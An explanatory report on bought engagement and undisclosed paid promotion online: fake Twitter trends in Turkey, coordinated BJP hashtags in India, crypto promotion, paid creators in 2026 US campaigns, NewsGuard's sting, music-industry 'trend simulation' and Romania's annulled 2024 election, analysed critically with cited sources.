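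Deleting the posts left other users with nothing to report. It also emptied the search results, so a client such as a betting site could post first and appear at the top, and it hid the activity from people whose accounts the sellers had hijacked. The researchers signed up a test account for a free-follower offer, and the operators used it to post 563 times in six months. Of 1,031 accounts the researchers examined by hand, 486 appeared to belong to real people. Some of these people supported the opposition in their own posts, while their accounts briefly declared love for President Erdoğan. The researchers contacted 13 owners, who either hadn't known about the activity or felt they couldn't do much about it.

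In a 1% sample of all tweets, Elmas and colleagues found 19,485 phrases that sellers had promoted in this way between June 2015 and September 2019, using 108,682 accounts. In the summer of 2019, these phrases made up 47.5% of Turkey's top five trends on an average day and about 20% of the top ten worldwide. The researchers estimate that 95% of attempts succeeded. The real rate is probably lower, because the sample would often miss bursts of fewer than about 400 posts, and small bursts are the most likely to fail.

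Many kinds of customers bought fake trends. About a third of the phrases that trended in 2019 were adverts, mostly for betting sites. Another 19% were appeals to the government, such as requests for jobs for food engineers, and 12% concerned party politics. One group of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the main opposition party and 80 for the governing party, so its operators were evidently selling a service rather than supporting a cause. ÇiftlikBank, a Ponzi scheme that posed as a farming company, used fake trends 29 times. When people became suspicious of it, it promoted the phrase "We trust in ÇiftlikBank". Its head fled in 2018 after taking $129 million.

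Some fake trends later became real ones. In September 2018, hired accounts pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto Twitter's trending list, where it caused a public argument. Most of the attention was negative, but several academic papers later treated the hashtag as the work of ordinary Turks. Anyone who used it to judge public opinion of refugees was therefore relying partly on paid activity. The researchers alerted Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020, but an updated version of their paper reports that the practice was still going on in February 2021.

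### Organised hashtags in India

Trends can also mislead when the accounts are real. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 WhatsApp groups that supported India's governing party, the BJP, around the 2019 general election. They found messages announcing 75 hashtag campaigns. Each message gave a hashtag, a date, a time and a link to a document of ready-made tweets, about 60 on average. Some organisers asked people to alter the wording a little before posting, but many didn't.

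One campaign, praising Prime Minister Narendra Modi, was due to start at 9 a.m. on 19 March 2019. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 of the ready-made tweets. By 9:30, the hashtag had appeared in 4,800 tweets and was trending across India, where it trended for eight hours. Of the 75 campaigns, 69 produced a nationwide trend, typically after about 5,000 tweets in half an hour, and 32 received coverage in other media.

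In the average campaign, only 141 participants copied the ready-made tweets. The rest of the activity came from retweets, people who wrote their own versions, and users who joined in because they had seen the hashtag. The researchers couldn't fully separate these groups, so it isn't clear how much the organisers achieved by themselves and how much they owed to the party's popularity.

Jakesch and colleagues found no sign that anyone paid the participants, most of whom joined only one or two campaigns. But 16 of the 50 most active described themselves as members of the BJP's social media department, and Modi's official app offered the same tweets for 42 of the campaigns. By searching for other hashtags with an unusual amount of repeated text, the researchers estimated that there were 624 to 1,131 such campaigns over several years. They also saw the rival Congress party using similar methods.

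In Turkey the apparent supporters often didn't support anything. Most of the Indian participants probably meant what they posted, but the lists gave a false impression of spontaneity. A user who saw the hashtag couldn't tell that a few hundred people had arranged to start it at nine o'clock.

### Hashtag flooding

People also use large numbers of posts to hide other posts. In hashtag flooding, they fill a hashtag with so much irrelevant material that anyone searching it struggles to find the relevant posts. If demonstrators post 50 times an hour under a hashtag and hired accounts add 950 watch adverts an hour, a reader who scrolls through the latest 40 posts will find, on average, two about the demonstration.

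Flooding can work even with very poor fake accounts, because they only need to get in the way and don't have to pass for real people as fake satisfied customers do. Flooding works best where the newest posts come first. A ranked list would push down adverts that nobody engages with, so the organiser would have to buy engagement for them too.

Flooding a hashtag with unrelated posts may help it to trend while making it useless. In June 2020, fans of Korean pop music did this openly with their own accounts, filling #WhiteLivesMatter with clips of their favourite singers. The hashtag trended, and many people who clicked on it saw K-pop posts. In other cases it is hard to know whether anyone intended to bury a topic, because ordinary spammers also attach popular hashtags to their adverts.

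### Cryptocurrency promotion

To find out who else uses fake accounts, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues looked at what the accounts in their experiment had promoted for others. Most of it was non-political, such as cryptocurrency scams and commercial promotion.

Fake engagement is unusually well suited to promoting cryptocurrency. A new coin often has no use except that somebody else may pay more for it later, so the main reason to buy it is evidence that other people want it. A product like face cream, by contrast, still has to work, or customers won't buy it again.

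A promoter can raise a coin's price with few real buyers, as this invented example shows. An organiser creates two million coins, keeps half, and puts the other million on an automated exchange along with $10,000. Many such exchanges set prices so that the number of coins they hold multiplied by the number of dollars they hold stays constant. The coin therefore starts at one cent. Fake accounts then spread excitement about it, and 300 real people spend $100 each on it. The exchange now holds $40,000 and only 250,000 coins, so the price has risen to 16 cents. Because this rise is genuine and publicly visible, it also advertises the coin.

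The organiser then sells the million coins they held back and receives $32,000. The exchange is left with $8,000 and 1.25 million coins, and the price falls to about 0.6 cents. If the 300 buyers all sell too, they get back $3,000 of their $30,000. All this can happen before a platform deletes any of the accounts.

### Political customers

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that the political use of these accounts has grown each year, but don't give percentages. On X, accounts from the 2025 experiment had reposted attacks on the Biden administration and on the EU's Digital Services Act. On Bluesky they followed critics of Donald Trump, and on Facebook they followed Indian politicians and opponents of Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Content praising China's armed forces appeared on four platforms. Some of this activity may be meant to make the accounts look ordinary, so a repost or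 follow doesn't necessarily mean that a customer paid for it.

Identifying the customer is even harder. In 2025, a seller in Vietnam supplied likes for the leader of a Dutch political party. Because anyone can order likes for a public post, the customer could have been the leader's campaign, a supporter, or an opponent who hoped people would discover that the likes were bought.

A case from Michigan combined accounts for hire with videos of people on the street. On 19 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported on at least 36 clips in which apparently ordinary people praised Haley Stevens, a candidate in the Democratic primary for the US Senate. According to EconoTimes' *Paid Sharing of Haley Stevens Clips Drew Millions of Views* (2026), the clips appeared in August on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and disinformation researchers traced most of the accounts that shared them to India.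 The account holders received between $1 and $5 per 1,000 views. Νιάκα (2026) explains in *Αμερικανικές εκλογές* ("American elections") that viewers had no way of knowing about the payments and that it remains unclear who funded them. Singh (2026), in *From Kenya To The US Midterms*, describes reports that Indian consultants were involved in covert online campaigns as far back as Kenya's 2022 presidential election, where it is also unclear who provided the money.

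Stevens lost the 4 August primary by about 15,000 votes out of almost 1.5 million (Traugott, 2026). Nobody can tell from the result whether the clips helped her, because the margin without them is unknown. If the clips first appeared in August, they also had only a few days to influence voters.

The millions of views are not good evidence of influence either, since many of the viewers may have lived outside Michigan. Paying by the view also gives the people who post the clips a reason to cheat. At the 2025 price, 1,000 fake views on X cost about six cents, so someone who earned even $1 per 1,000 views could profit by buying them. It is unknown whether anyone did this in Michigan. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation into Russian operators who used bots to inflate the view counts of their own posts before the midterm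 elections. The posts included fabricated clips of film stars attacking Democrats.

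## How are real people paid to make a product or a candidate look popular?

Platforms delete many of the fake accounts that engagement sellers use. Paid creators' accounts are less likely to be deleted, because the creators are real people and the likes on their videos may come from real viewers who enjoy them. Viewers often don't know that someone paid for the videos.

### From client to feed

Clients often hire creators through other companies. Josh Greene, a left-wing commentator with nearly 800,000 followers, received $21,500 from Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran unsuccessfully for governor of California in 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, Steyer's campaign hired the strategy firm Group Project, which hired Gutsy Media, which paid Greene through his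 agency, UnderCurrent. The *Times* could trace these payments because California makes campaigns report what their contractors pay to others, which candidates for Congress don't have to do.

Each of these intermediaries has a different role. The strategy firm chooses the message and the audience, the talent agency looks after its creators' interests, and an online marketplace lets a client recruit many low-cost creators at once. Group Project used a marketplace called SideShift for Steyer, according to the news site Semafor. The campaign's brief to creators listed policies to mention, supplied sample content and named the audiences Steyer wanted, such as women under 55, Black voters and liberals around Los Angeles and San Francisco. It described young voters as "anemic toward Tom".

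Creators hired through intermediaries also may not know who is paying them. In June 2026, the agency Activate HQ offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, money for videos about rising living costs. Boyle had to ask to find out that the client was Majority Forward, a group that supports Democrats and doesn't name its donors. The agency told her by email that her videos would carry no paid-partnership label and wouldn't mention the group, which put her off. Majority Forward says that the emails only explained the federal rules and that it followed those rules.

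Some creators may never find out whose money they are taking. In *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) mention a case in which Kremlin-linked money reached American influencers through a US content company.

The three researchers mapped the industry for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. Their map links political actors, government bodies, creators, intermediaries, platforms and audiences through payments, rules, power and access. For example, a creator might praise a politician in return for an interview instead of a fee. Platforms also pay creators directly, so a political video may earn money even if nobody commissioned it. An earlier report from the Center, summarised in CADE's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging*, found that intermediaries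 sometimes coordinate creators' messages and arrange efforts to boost engagement, largely out of public view.

### One famous endorser or hundreds of unknown creators

A client can pay one person with a large following. Steyer's campaign paid a total of $400,000 to Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has over 14 million TikTok followers. Katie Porter, another unsuccessful candidate in the same race, paid the lifestyle creator Avery Cyrus $25,000 for what appeared to be a single post.

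Some creators publish their prices. Dominick McGee, a right-wing commentator known as Dom Lucre, launched a website in January 2026 that asks $15,000 for a post on X beginning with "BREAKING" or "DEVELOPING". The Miami Herald's *Political money is flowing to influencers. But from whom?*, another *Times* reprint, reports that he listed 11 successful examples. One, posted a few hours before the House of Representatives voted on a tax bill, criticised Barack Obama for opposing it. McGee's site doesn't name the client. The post had 1.3 million views, which works out at about $11.50 per 1,000 views at the listed price.

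A famous endorser offers an audience that already trusts them, but those followers may also notice when the endorser starts acting differently. Espina lives in Texas and had barely mentioned the California race before he endorsed Steyer, and people asked in hundreds of comments why he was suddenly so interested. He said he didn't need to label his posts because the campaign had hired him as an adviser on Latino issues and wasn't paying him to post.

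The alternative is a volume campaign, which pays for hundreds of similar posts from little-known accounts. Marketers call this a UGC (user-generated content) campaign, even though the users are paid. In the *New York Times* article *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, Bensinger and Thompson (2026) identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One of them, "Drew", seemed to be a young man near Dallas who was struggling with his grocery bills. He was really Alex Forrester, from Utah, who later admitted in a video that he didn't live in Texas and that all of his earlier posts were paid for.

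Unknown creators are unlikely to be caught acting out of character, because they have no audience that knows them. Paige Dunmeyer, who lives in Kansas City, Missouri, posted dozens of videos for Steyer. Weeks later she complained from another account about prices "here in Michigan" and urged people to vote for Haley Stevens. On a third account, she talked about affordability in Wisconsin. Steyer's campaign paid her $1,320, and she has earned over $30,000 on SideShift from political and commercial work. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, at least 87 people registered with SideShift posted for Steyer or Stevens or shared clips supporting James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Most of their posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them.

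### Why ranked feeds favour volume

Each post has a separate chance of reaching many strangers, even if the account has no followers, because a ranked feed can show people posts from unknown accounts.

Suppose that one video in 500 gets a million views and the rest get about 300 each (these numbers are invented). If each video has a chance p of becoming a hit, the chance that at least one of n videos does so is:

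1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At $30 a video, the campaign's chances are as follows:

| Videos | Cost | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 0.2% |
| 50 | $1,500 | 10% |
| 833 | $24,990 | 81% |
| 2,000 | $60,000 | 98% |

The videos in the third row cost about as much in total as Cyrus's one post. On average they would bring in 1.9 million views, most of them from one or two videos. The reach of Cyrus's post also depended on chance. Her 9.5 million followers gave it much better odds than any one of those videos, but a single post gave only one chance to reach a large audience.

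The formula assumes that the videos succeed or fail independently, so it can overestimate the chances of success. If all 833 creators read out the same dull script, they will probably all fail. A platform may also rank similar posts lower, as X does. But an organiser can do better than the formula suggests by watching which videos succeed in the first week and ordering more like them.

One of Forrester's videos, which compared living costs in Texas and California, had nearly 3 million views. If the group paid $30 for it, 1,000 views cost one cent, compared with about 63 cents for the adverts in the NATO centre's 2025 test. The true price of a volume campaign is higher, because the group also paid for all the videos that hardly anyone watched.

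Influence Industry Project's *Small Audiences, Big Impact*, on the 2024 US elections, lists other reasons to use small accounts, including rising advertising costs, declining trust in traditional media and payments that are harder to trace. Small accounts also charge low fees. In an economics paper based on 21,854 payments from brands, Smith found that pay rises linearly with the number of followers, and that someone with 10,000 followers earns about $145 per sponsored post. If a ranked feed gives small accounts more reach than their follower counts suggest, a client who pays by follower count gets more reach for the money.

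Paying many people to post can also give the impression that several people independently hold the same opinion, which a single endorser can't do, however famous. Someone who sees four women complain about the same prices in one evening will probably assume that each is giving her own opinion.

### Undisclosed promotion of apps

Commercial clients run volume campaigns on a larger scale. Indicator's *Crying girls will make you rich* examined more than half a dozen such campaigns, which together drew over 2 billion views in about a year, mostly on TikTok. The companies typically recruited between a handful and several dozen creators and told them to open new accounts, so the campaigns didn't use the creators' existing followings.

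One of the companies was Tea, a dating-safety app that lost users' trust after a data breach in July 2025. At least a dozen TikTok accounts existed only to promote it. On the most successful one, a woman said repeatedly that Tea had exposed her husband's infidelity, and for eight months she kept announcing that she would leave him "tomorrow". The account's nearly 300 videos drew more than 60 million views. The woman is a professional creator in Miami, and she still seems to be with the man in the videos.

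AI study apps used the same approach. Indicator found thousands of videos praising such apps on TikTok and, to a lesser extent, Instagram. Most showed young women who appeared to be students. One account posted more than 100 versions of a warning that using ChatGPT would get people expelled and that they should use a "proper" AI for university, such as Jenni. Dozens of accounts promoted Jenni in this way. Some hinted at the connection in their profiles, with phrases like "Growing jenni", but over a third didn't, and none of the videos Indicator reviewed mentioned payment. The recruiters promised cash bonuses for viral hits. At least one creator was apparently still in high school.

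Mindgrasp, the company behind Jenni, also ran its own accounts showing angry professors accusing students of cheating. Actors and company employees played both parts. One of these accounts had over 8 million views. The videos in the study-app campaign first frighten students about a rival product and then recommend the client's. Because the scenes look like they take place in real classrooms, students have little reason to suspect that the software company wrote them.

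TikTok requires creators to label such videos. After Indicator sent the company more than 60 accounts from the various campaigns, most or all of the videos on several accounts disappeared, though it isn't clear whether TikTok or the campaigns removed them. Creators have a financial reason to leave the label off. Smith found that posts with labels such as #ad got about 30% fewer likes on Instagram than ordinary ones, or 19% fewer after allowing for differences in how much effort creators put in. The comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the label and how much from people disliking adverts.

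Influencers who hide that they are paid sometimes also deceive viewers in a more serious way. *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) discusses a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into young influencers hired by Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The influencers posted faked videos of themselves winning bets. A "paid partnership" notice would have told viewers who was behind the videos, but viewers would still have believed the winnings were real.

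### Clipping

Clippers are paid to cut short extracts from a long stream, podcast or interview and post them from many accounts. A two-hour interview may contain 50 usable extracts, so a client gets plenty of material without writing a script or hiring an actor. The words in a clip are usually genuine, but the viewer doesn't know that the people sharing it were paid.

The marketplaces for this work are easy to join. Thred's *Wait, is everything a stealth marketing campaign*, which summarises a magazine investigation, reports that agencies recruit ordinary people on the chat service Discord to post clips promoting anything from Justin Bieber to skincare brands. *Influencers Got Payouts to Post Pro-Talarico Content* (Chalfant, 2026) relays a *Times* report that a group called Frontier Media distributed money to creators who posted in support of the politician Talarico.

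Payment by the view suits clipping because it moves the risk from the client to the clipper. A client who pays $30 a post loses that money when nobody watches the video. If the client pays only for views, the clipper goes unpaid instead. In exchange, the client pays far more for a hit. At the $1 to $5 per 1,000 views that people received for sharing the Stevens clips, 3 million views would cost $3,000 to $15,000.

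Some companies run the accounts themselves instead of using independent clippers. Joe Lim told New York Magazine (*Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign*, 2026) that his company, Floodify, had 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak and posted about 50,000 videos on a typical day. That is less than one video a day per account, so most of the accounts could have avoided looking unusually busy. Lim says Floodify promoted music for all the major record labels. He also estimates that 90% of what people see online is disguised advertising, but this is a guess by someone who used to sell such advertising.

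### "Trend simulation" in the music business

Music labels have a special reason to want many posts, since each TikTok video that uses a song helps the song look popular and might itself become a hit. According to the trade newsletter Influence Weekly, Universal Music Group has had its own app, House of Carmen, since September 2024, and uses it to pay people with at least 1,000 followers to post on TikTok and Instagram.

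In March 2026, Jesse Coren and Andrew Spelman, the founders of the agency Chaotic Good Projects, described their methods to *Billboard* journalist Kristin Robinson in front of an audience. Spelman called one method "trend simulation". According to his remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *This Is What a Music Industry ‘Plant’ Looks Like in 2026* (2026), the agency studies what does well on TikTok and recreates it on a large scale. It posts a client's song from so many accounts that the song appears to be trending, in the hope that real users will then take it up.

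The agency also ran what it called narrative campaigns, in which its accounts commented on other people's posts about a client. According to Levin (2026), in *Chaotic Good, Explained*, Coren reasoned that most people who see a video about a new album adopt the opinion of the first comment, even if they haven't heard the whole record. Spelman said, for example, that as soon as an artist finishes performing on the television show *Saturday Night Live*, the agency should post a hundred times that the performance was the best of the year.

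Trend simulation makes it look as if many people are using a song, while a narrative campaign makes it look as if they admire it. Listeners can check the apparent admiration against their own opinion by listening to the song, but they have no practical way to check how many people are really using it.

The interview caused little trouble until the singer Eliza McLamb wrote an essay about it. Robinson recalls in the newsletter Can't Get Much Higher that the founders were very happy with the interview the day it came out, so they evidently didn't think they had admitted anything damaging. Their clients included Geese, an indie band from Brooklyn whose fans believed it had risen on merit. *Wired* called the excitement about the band a "psyop", and the agency then removed its client list and its description of narrative campaigns from its website. Garbage Day's *The Geese Psyop Is A Psyop* argued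 that *Wired* had taken the agency's boasts at face value.

Part of the agency's defence is that people run its pages, not bots. Coren said that "a large network of both employees and contractors" operates the accounts, but DW's *Fake TikTok fans and pop music's 'unethical' marketing* (2026) describes an automated system spread over thousands of iPhones. Spelman said that iPhones had overrun the office, which sounds like a phone farm, though employees can also operate many phones by hand. The difference matters to a platform looking for automated behaviour and much less to a listener, who is misled either way into thinking that a hundred fans loved the performance.

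Others defend the agency by pointing out that people have always paid to promote music. The A.V. Club's *Congratulations, you discovered digital marketing* makes this argument in its title. In the 1950s, American record companies gave radio presenters cash and gifts to play their songs, a practice known as payola. An executive at Casablanca Records later wrote that in the 1970s he had bribed the editor in charge of *Billboard*'s charts. In the 1990s, labels sometimes paid shop staff to scan the same CDs repeatedly. Robinson adds that people in the industry tell her privately they are relieved that artists no longer have to make ten TikTok videos a day themselves.

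The history is accurate, but it doesn't help the agency much. The US outlawed payola in 1960 because stations presented paid plays as their own choices. In 2005, Sony BMG paid $10 million and Warner paid $5 million to settle cases about bribes to radio presenters. This suggests that audiences have objected to hidden payments for as long as labels have made them. Stefania Aronin, who records dance music as Nala, agrees that artists have always had to promote themselves, but she buys ordinary adverts for her posts and told Levin that people hate feeling deceived.

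The artist may know little about what the agency does. When *Rolling Stone* asked Geese about the affair, the singer, Cameron Winter, said the band had learned that it should attend the video calls about how its records would be advertised (Graves, 2026, *Geese on Psyop Claims*).

### Paid creators in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns paid ordinary users to post well before 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Social Media Influencers and the 2020 U.S. Election* presents researchers' argument that groups of small accounts had the same aims as bots, which were to influence what platforms recommend or treat as a trend. By 2026 the method was routine enough that campaigns advertised the jobs.

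Steyer's campaign used both strategies. It paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each and offered others as little as $10 a post. It also advertised $1,000 a month for supportive content. Some creators said in emails that the campaign paid them to post three times a day. If these creators were the ones paid $1,000 a month, they earned about $11 a post.

Steyer, a 68-year-old hedge-fund billionaire campaigning as an economic populist, had more reason than most candidates to want other people to speak for him. On 15 May, the gossip account The Shade Room asked its 28 million Instagram followers whether they backed his plan to block a media merger. The post got over 17,000 likes. The account added a note about the arrangement six days later, and campaign records showed a $25,000 payment.

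Kaitlyn Hennessy and Beatrice Gomberg, two creators who supported Steyer's rival Xavier Becerra, were among the first to identify the unlabelled posts. They complained to the state regulator. Steyer's campaign replied that it had told creators to disclose the payments and that doing so was their responsibility. The regulator investigated and closed the case without fines, according to Linzer and colleagues.

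Some of the support for Steyer may not have cost him anything. Accounts that repost whatever is popular spread one of the paid posts further. A dozen Instagram accounts also shared the same attack on Becerra at the same moment, but Semafor couldn't establish whether anyone had paid them. Steyer's campaign circulated an analysis by the company Cyabra, which suggested that thousands of fake profiles and some real creators were working together against him. Becerra's financial records show no payments to those creators.

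Republican groups buy the same services. Since late 2023, the party's national committee and its committee for House elections have paid almost $875,000 to Creator Grid, which connects candidates with conservative influencers. In March 2026, dozens of popular pro-Trump accounts criticised a *New York Times* reporter who had sent questions to a Republican senator. Only one of them, Jessica Reed Kraus, labelled her post as a paid partnership. She deleted it within hours, after receiving a text message urging her to take it down, and told the *Times* she couldn't remember who had sent the message. The senator's spokesperson said neither the senator nor his campaign had paid for the posts.

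Interest groups also hire creators to influence legislation and public policy. Bensinger and Thompson's article mentions paid campaigns against a bill that the cryptocurrency industry supported and in favour of stricter rules for AI. On the other side of the AI debate, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles favourable to the industry. This is uncertain because few of the posts mentioned a sponsor and the conclusion rests partly on connections between the campaigns.

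In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) investigated a set of videos whose client is also hard to identify. Actors read out nearly identical, sensational attacks on Democrats, which reached millions of viewers. Tani describes the actors' employer as a new kind of video business that profits from political division. Such a business might not need a political client if views of its videos bring in enough money.

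Paid support can be sincere. Greene says he turns down offers every day and takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. Linzer and colleagues agree that payment and belief often go together. But Kamala Harris's former digital chief, Rob Flaherty, says some creators asked for thousands of dollars in 2024 and threatened to endorse Donald Trump if they didn't get it, and a viewer can't tell those creators from Greene. Even a sincere creator might post more often about a candidate who pays, or criticise that candidate less.

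Secret payments also hurt unpaid creators, because viewers start to suspect everyone of being paid. In Texas, opponents of the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett accused her online supporters of secretly taking money, and nobody could prove who had or hadn't. Suzanne Lambert, a comedian with 1.3 million followers, now makes a point of saying that she has never been paid for an endorsement.

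### NewsGuard's sting

Campaign records show which creators took money, but not how many others would have hidden a payment if someone had asked. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tried to find out in October 2026. It invented a consultancy called R&H Strategies and emailed 60 political influencers, offering each between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video in support of a congressional candidate. It adapted the offer to each influencer's politics. The condition was that they must not tell viewers about the payment. Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) gives the results:

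| Response | Influencers | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Interested, with no objection to the condition | 21 | 35% |
| Declined | 5 | 8% |
| Asked about the condition | 2 | 3% |
| No response reported | 32 | 53% |

*Pay to Say* (NewsGuard, 2026) found that 21 of 60 TikTok influencers (35%) were interested in discussing an offer to promote candidates without disclosure. NewsGuard's headline that 35% "agree" to do so is too strong. NewsGuard then spoke by phone to 12 of the 21 or their representatives, and nine, or 15% of the 60, confirmed that they would hide the payment. Three of the nine confirmations came from talent managers, one of whom later denied having accepted anything. NewsGuard revealed the deception before anyone made a video or received any money.

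The 35% is also a share of everyone contacted. Among the 28 people whose responses are known, 75% were interested. The other 32 may have disapproved of the offer, taken it for spam or never opened the email, so neither percentage is a good estimate for influencers in general. The sting does show that an unknown firm could find at least nine people willing to take a secret political deal by sending 60 emails, and a real campaign could easily have done the same.

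According to its statement in Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), NewsGuard wanted to test how readily influencers would present paid messages as their own work. TikTok's rules complicate the test because the platform forbids paid political posts in the US, so a creator who labelled the video as paid risked having TikTok remove it. Sander Jennings, who received $22,000 from Porter's campaign, said that he and the campaign had agreed to put the payment notice in the comments for this reason. Anyone who accepted NewsGuard's offer was therefore willing to break TikTok's rule as well as hide the payment. Heather Overstreet, a conservative creator from Missouri, told the supposed consultants that this wasn't allowed, and later posted a recording of the call.

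Influencers with 50,000 to 150,000 followers were the most receptive. But there were only 60 people, split into three groups by follower count, so a few different answers could have changed that result.

### Governments as clients

Governments can offer creators jobs and access as well as fees. In August 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had secretly given government roles to several conservative military veterans with large online followings. They continued to promote the views of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and attack his critics, while the Pentagon declined to disclose their assignments. Cushing (2026), in *Cool Cool Cool*, mocks the department for choosing people with such modest followings. But a modest following may be an advantage, since the arrangement depends on readers believing these veterans are independent. Labelling individual posts as paid wouldn't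 fit this case very well, because nobody seems to have paid for any particular post.

City governments use creators for more ordinary purposes. In *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent* (Schiffrin, 2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found three kinds of relationship between creators and New York's city government under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The mayor's office sends news to selected influencers through a group on the messaging app Signal. Pilot programmes use creators to explain topics such as tenants' rights. In longer-established campaigns, the city pays influencers to inform people about voting, health care and rubbish collection.

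According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Mayor Mamdani’s Friendly Influencers and the Funding of Public Messaging*, members of the Signal group said it includes more than 200 influencers, some with as few as 5,000 followers and some with millions. The mayor's office didn't respond to requests for a list, so the researchers compiled their own list of 189 influencers with ties to the administration. They used image searches to identify people who had attended a press briefing in January, and added others based on their posts, press coverage and city contracts. Many of the 189 may never have received any money from the administration.

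A video that tells people where to vote can be useful whoever paid for it, and it may reach young residents who wouldn't read a city leaflet. Schiffrin objects that the public can't see what the city pays influencers who work through marketing agencies, and that their videos don't consistently disclose the payments. The problem gets worse if someone who is paid to explain tenants' rights also praises the mayor, because viewers can't tell whether the praise is connected to the fee.

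### The cost of a national campaign

American records show individual payments but not total spending. The best estimate for a national election comes from the Philippines. Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (*Covert political campaigning*, 2025) combined fieldwork with computational analysis to study the 2022 elections there. They identified 1,425 influencer accounts campaigning covertly on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, then used an economic model to estimate what the work would have cost.

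If clients paid for each post, the total was about $27 million, or $19,000 per account. If they paid influencers a regular retainer, it was $10.9 million, or $7,600 per account. The range is wide because the deals were informal and obscure, and nobody outside them knows which arrangement was more common. The difference also suggests why a client who wants many posts would prefer a retainer, since each extra post is another chance to spread widely at no added cost.

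## What happened in Romania's 2024 presidential election?

A poll from 15 to 20 November 2024 put Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist independent and former senior official, at 6.2% in Romania's presidential race. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.9%, as Šlerka recounts in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook* (2025). He said he had spent nothing on his campaign. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, largely because of how people had promoted him online.

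### From the first round to the courts

The court annulled the election within four days of confirming the result. According to the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), two candidates asked for an annulment on 27 November. The judges ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the public saw intelligence documents that President Klaus Iohannis had declassified. According to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), the documents alleged that covert, paid campaigns had promoted Georgescu and that 85,000 cyberattacks, probably with a foreign government's support, had targeted election systems. The court then ordered the whole election to start again, citing undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI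 in the campaign.

The electoral commission refused to register Georgescu for the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision, although he had no criminal conviction. George Simion of the nationalist party AUR led the first round on 4 May 2025, but the pro-EU mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan, won the runoff with 53.8%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*.

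The criminal cases against Georgescu mostly don't concern the TikTok campaign. In February 2025 prosecutors accused him of six offences, none of them connected with it. In August 2026 the High Court allowed a trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to go ahead (Dumitrescu (2026), *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Prosecutors allege that Potra's group planned to infiltrate protests after the annulment and provoke violence (Mares (2026), *Călin Georgescu va fi judecat pe fond*, "Georgescu will stand trial"). They accuse Georgescu of complicity, and he attended a hearing on 2 December 2026. Prosecutors also indicted him in November for an alleged €1.1 million fraud over a bank guarantee (Veridica, *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*, "Georgescu sent to trial in the fraud case"), but a conviction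 in either case wouldn't show that anyone manipulated TikTok.

### Creators who described a president without naming one

*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) lists three methods that investigators reported on TikTok: fake engagement, undisclosed promotion by small creators, and gifts during livestreams. The kind of evidence and the gaps in it differ for each method.

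About 130 creators with a combined following of 8 million took part in a campaign on FameUp, a Romanian marketplace for hiring creators. They received scripts about the qualities of a good president, and their videos did not name a candidate. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) put the fees at between 390 lei (about €78) and €1,000 a post.

The money apparently came from the centre-right National Liberal Party (PNL), which had its own candidate. An agency called Kensington Communication had commissioned the campaign for the party. The agency's hashtag meant "balance and seriousness", but the version on FameUp meant "balance and verticality" (uprightness). Hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu then appeared under the videos. Some creators wrote his name there themselves, according to *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024). When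 a video describes an ideal candidate without naming one, commenters can supply the name, so Georgescu's supporters could benefit from advertising that someone else had paid for.

Kensington says someone must have changed the hashtag on FameUp without its knowledge, and it filed a criminal complaint. FameUp denies having worked with Georgescu or anyone promoting him. The evidence fits a hijacked campaign better than a secret deal between PNL and Georgescu, but it doesn't show who hijacked it.

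The 2.4 million views of the creators' campaign were also few compared with those of Georgescu's own videos. One estimate that Šlerka cites implies that Georgescu's videos got about 150 million views between September and late November, while EDMO counted 62.7 million by the first round. The creators' total is about 2% of the first figure and 4% of the second. The creators may have reached people who wouldn't have watched a politician's videos, but on these numbers they can't explain most of his visibility.

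Several of the creators disclosed that they had been paid, but their videos still broke TikTok's ban on paid political posts. The disclosures also didn't tell viewers who had provided the money. FameUp paid through virtual wallets that gave no information about the source of the money. TikTok reportedly told Romanian officials that it had failed to detect the campaign.

In a more direct approach, an agency that claimed to be South African offered influencers €1,000 to share a video promoting Georgescu. Journalists at *Le Monde* concluded that the agency was a front for the Polish branch of a company that markets online casinos, but they didn't establish who the final client was.

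### Gifts on livestreams

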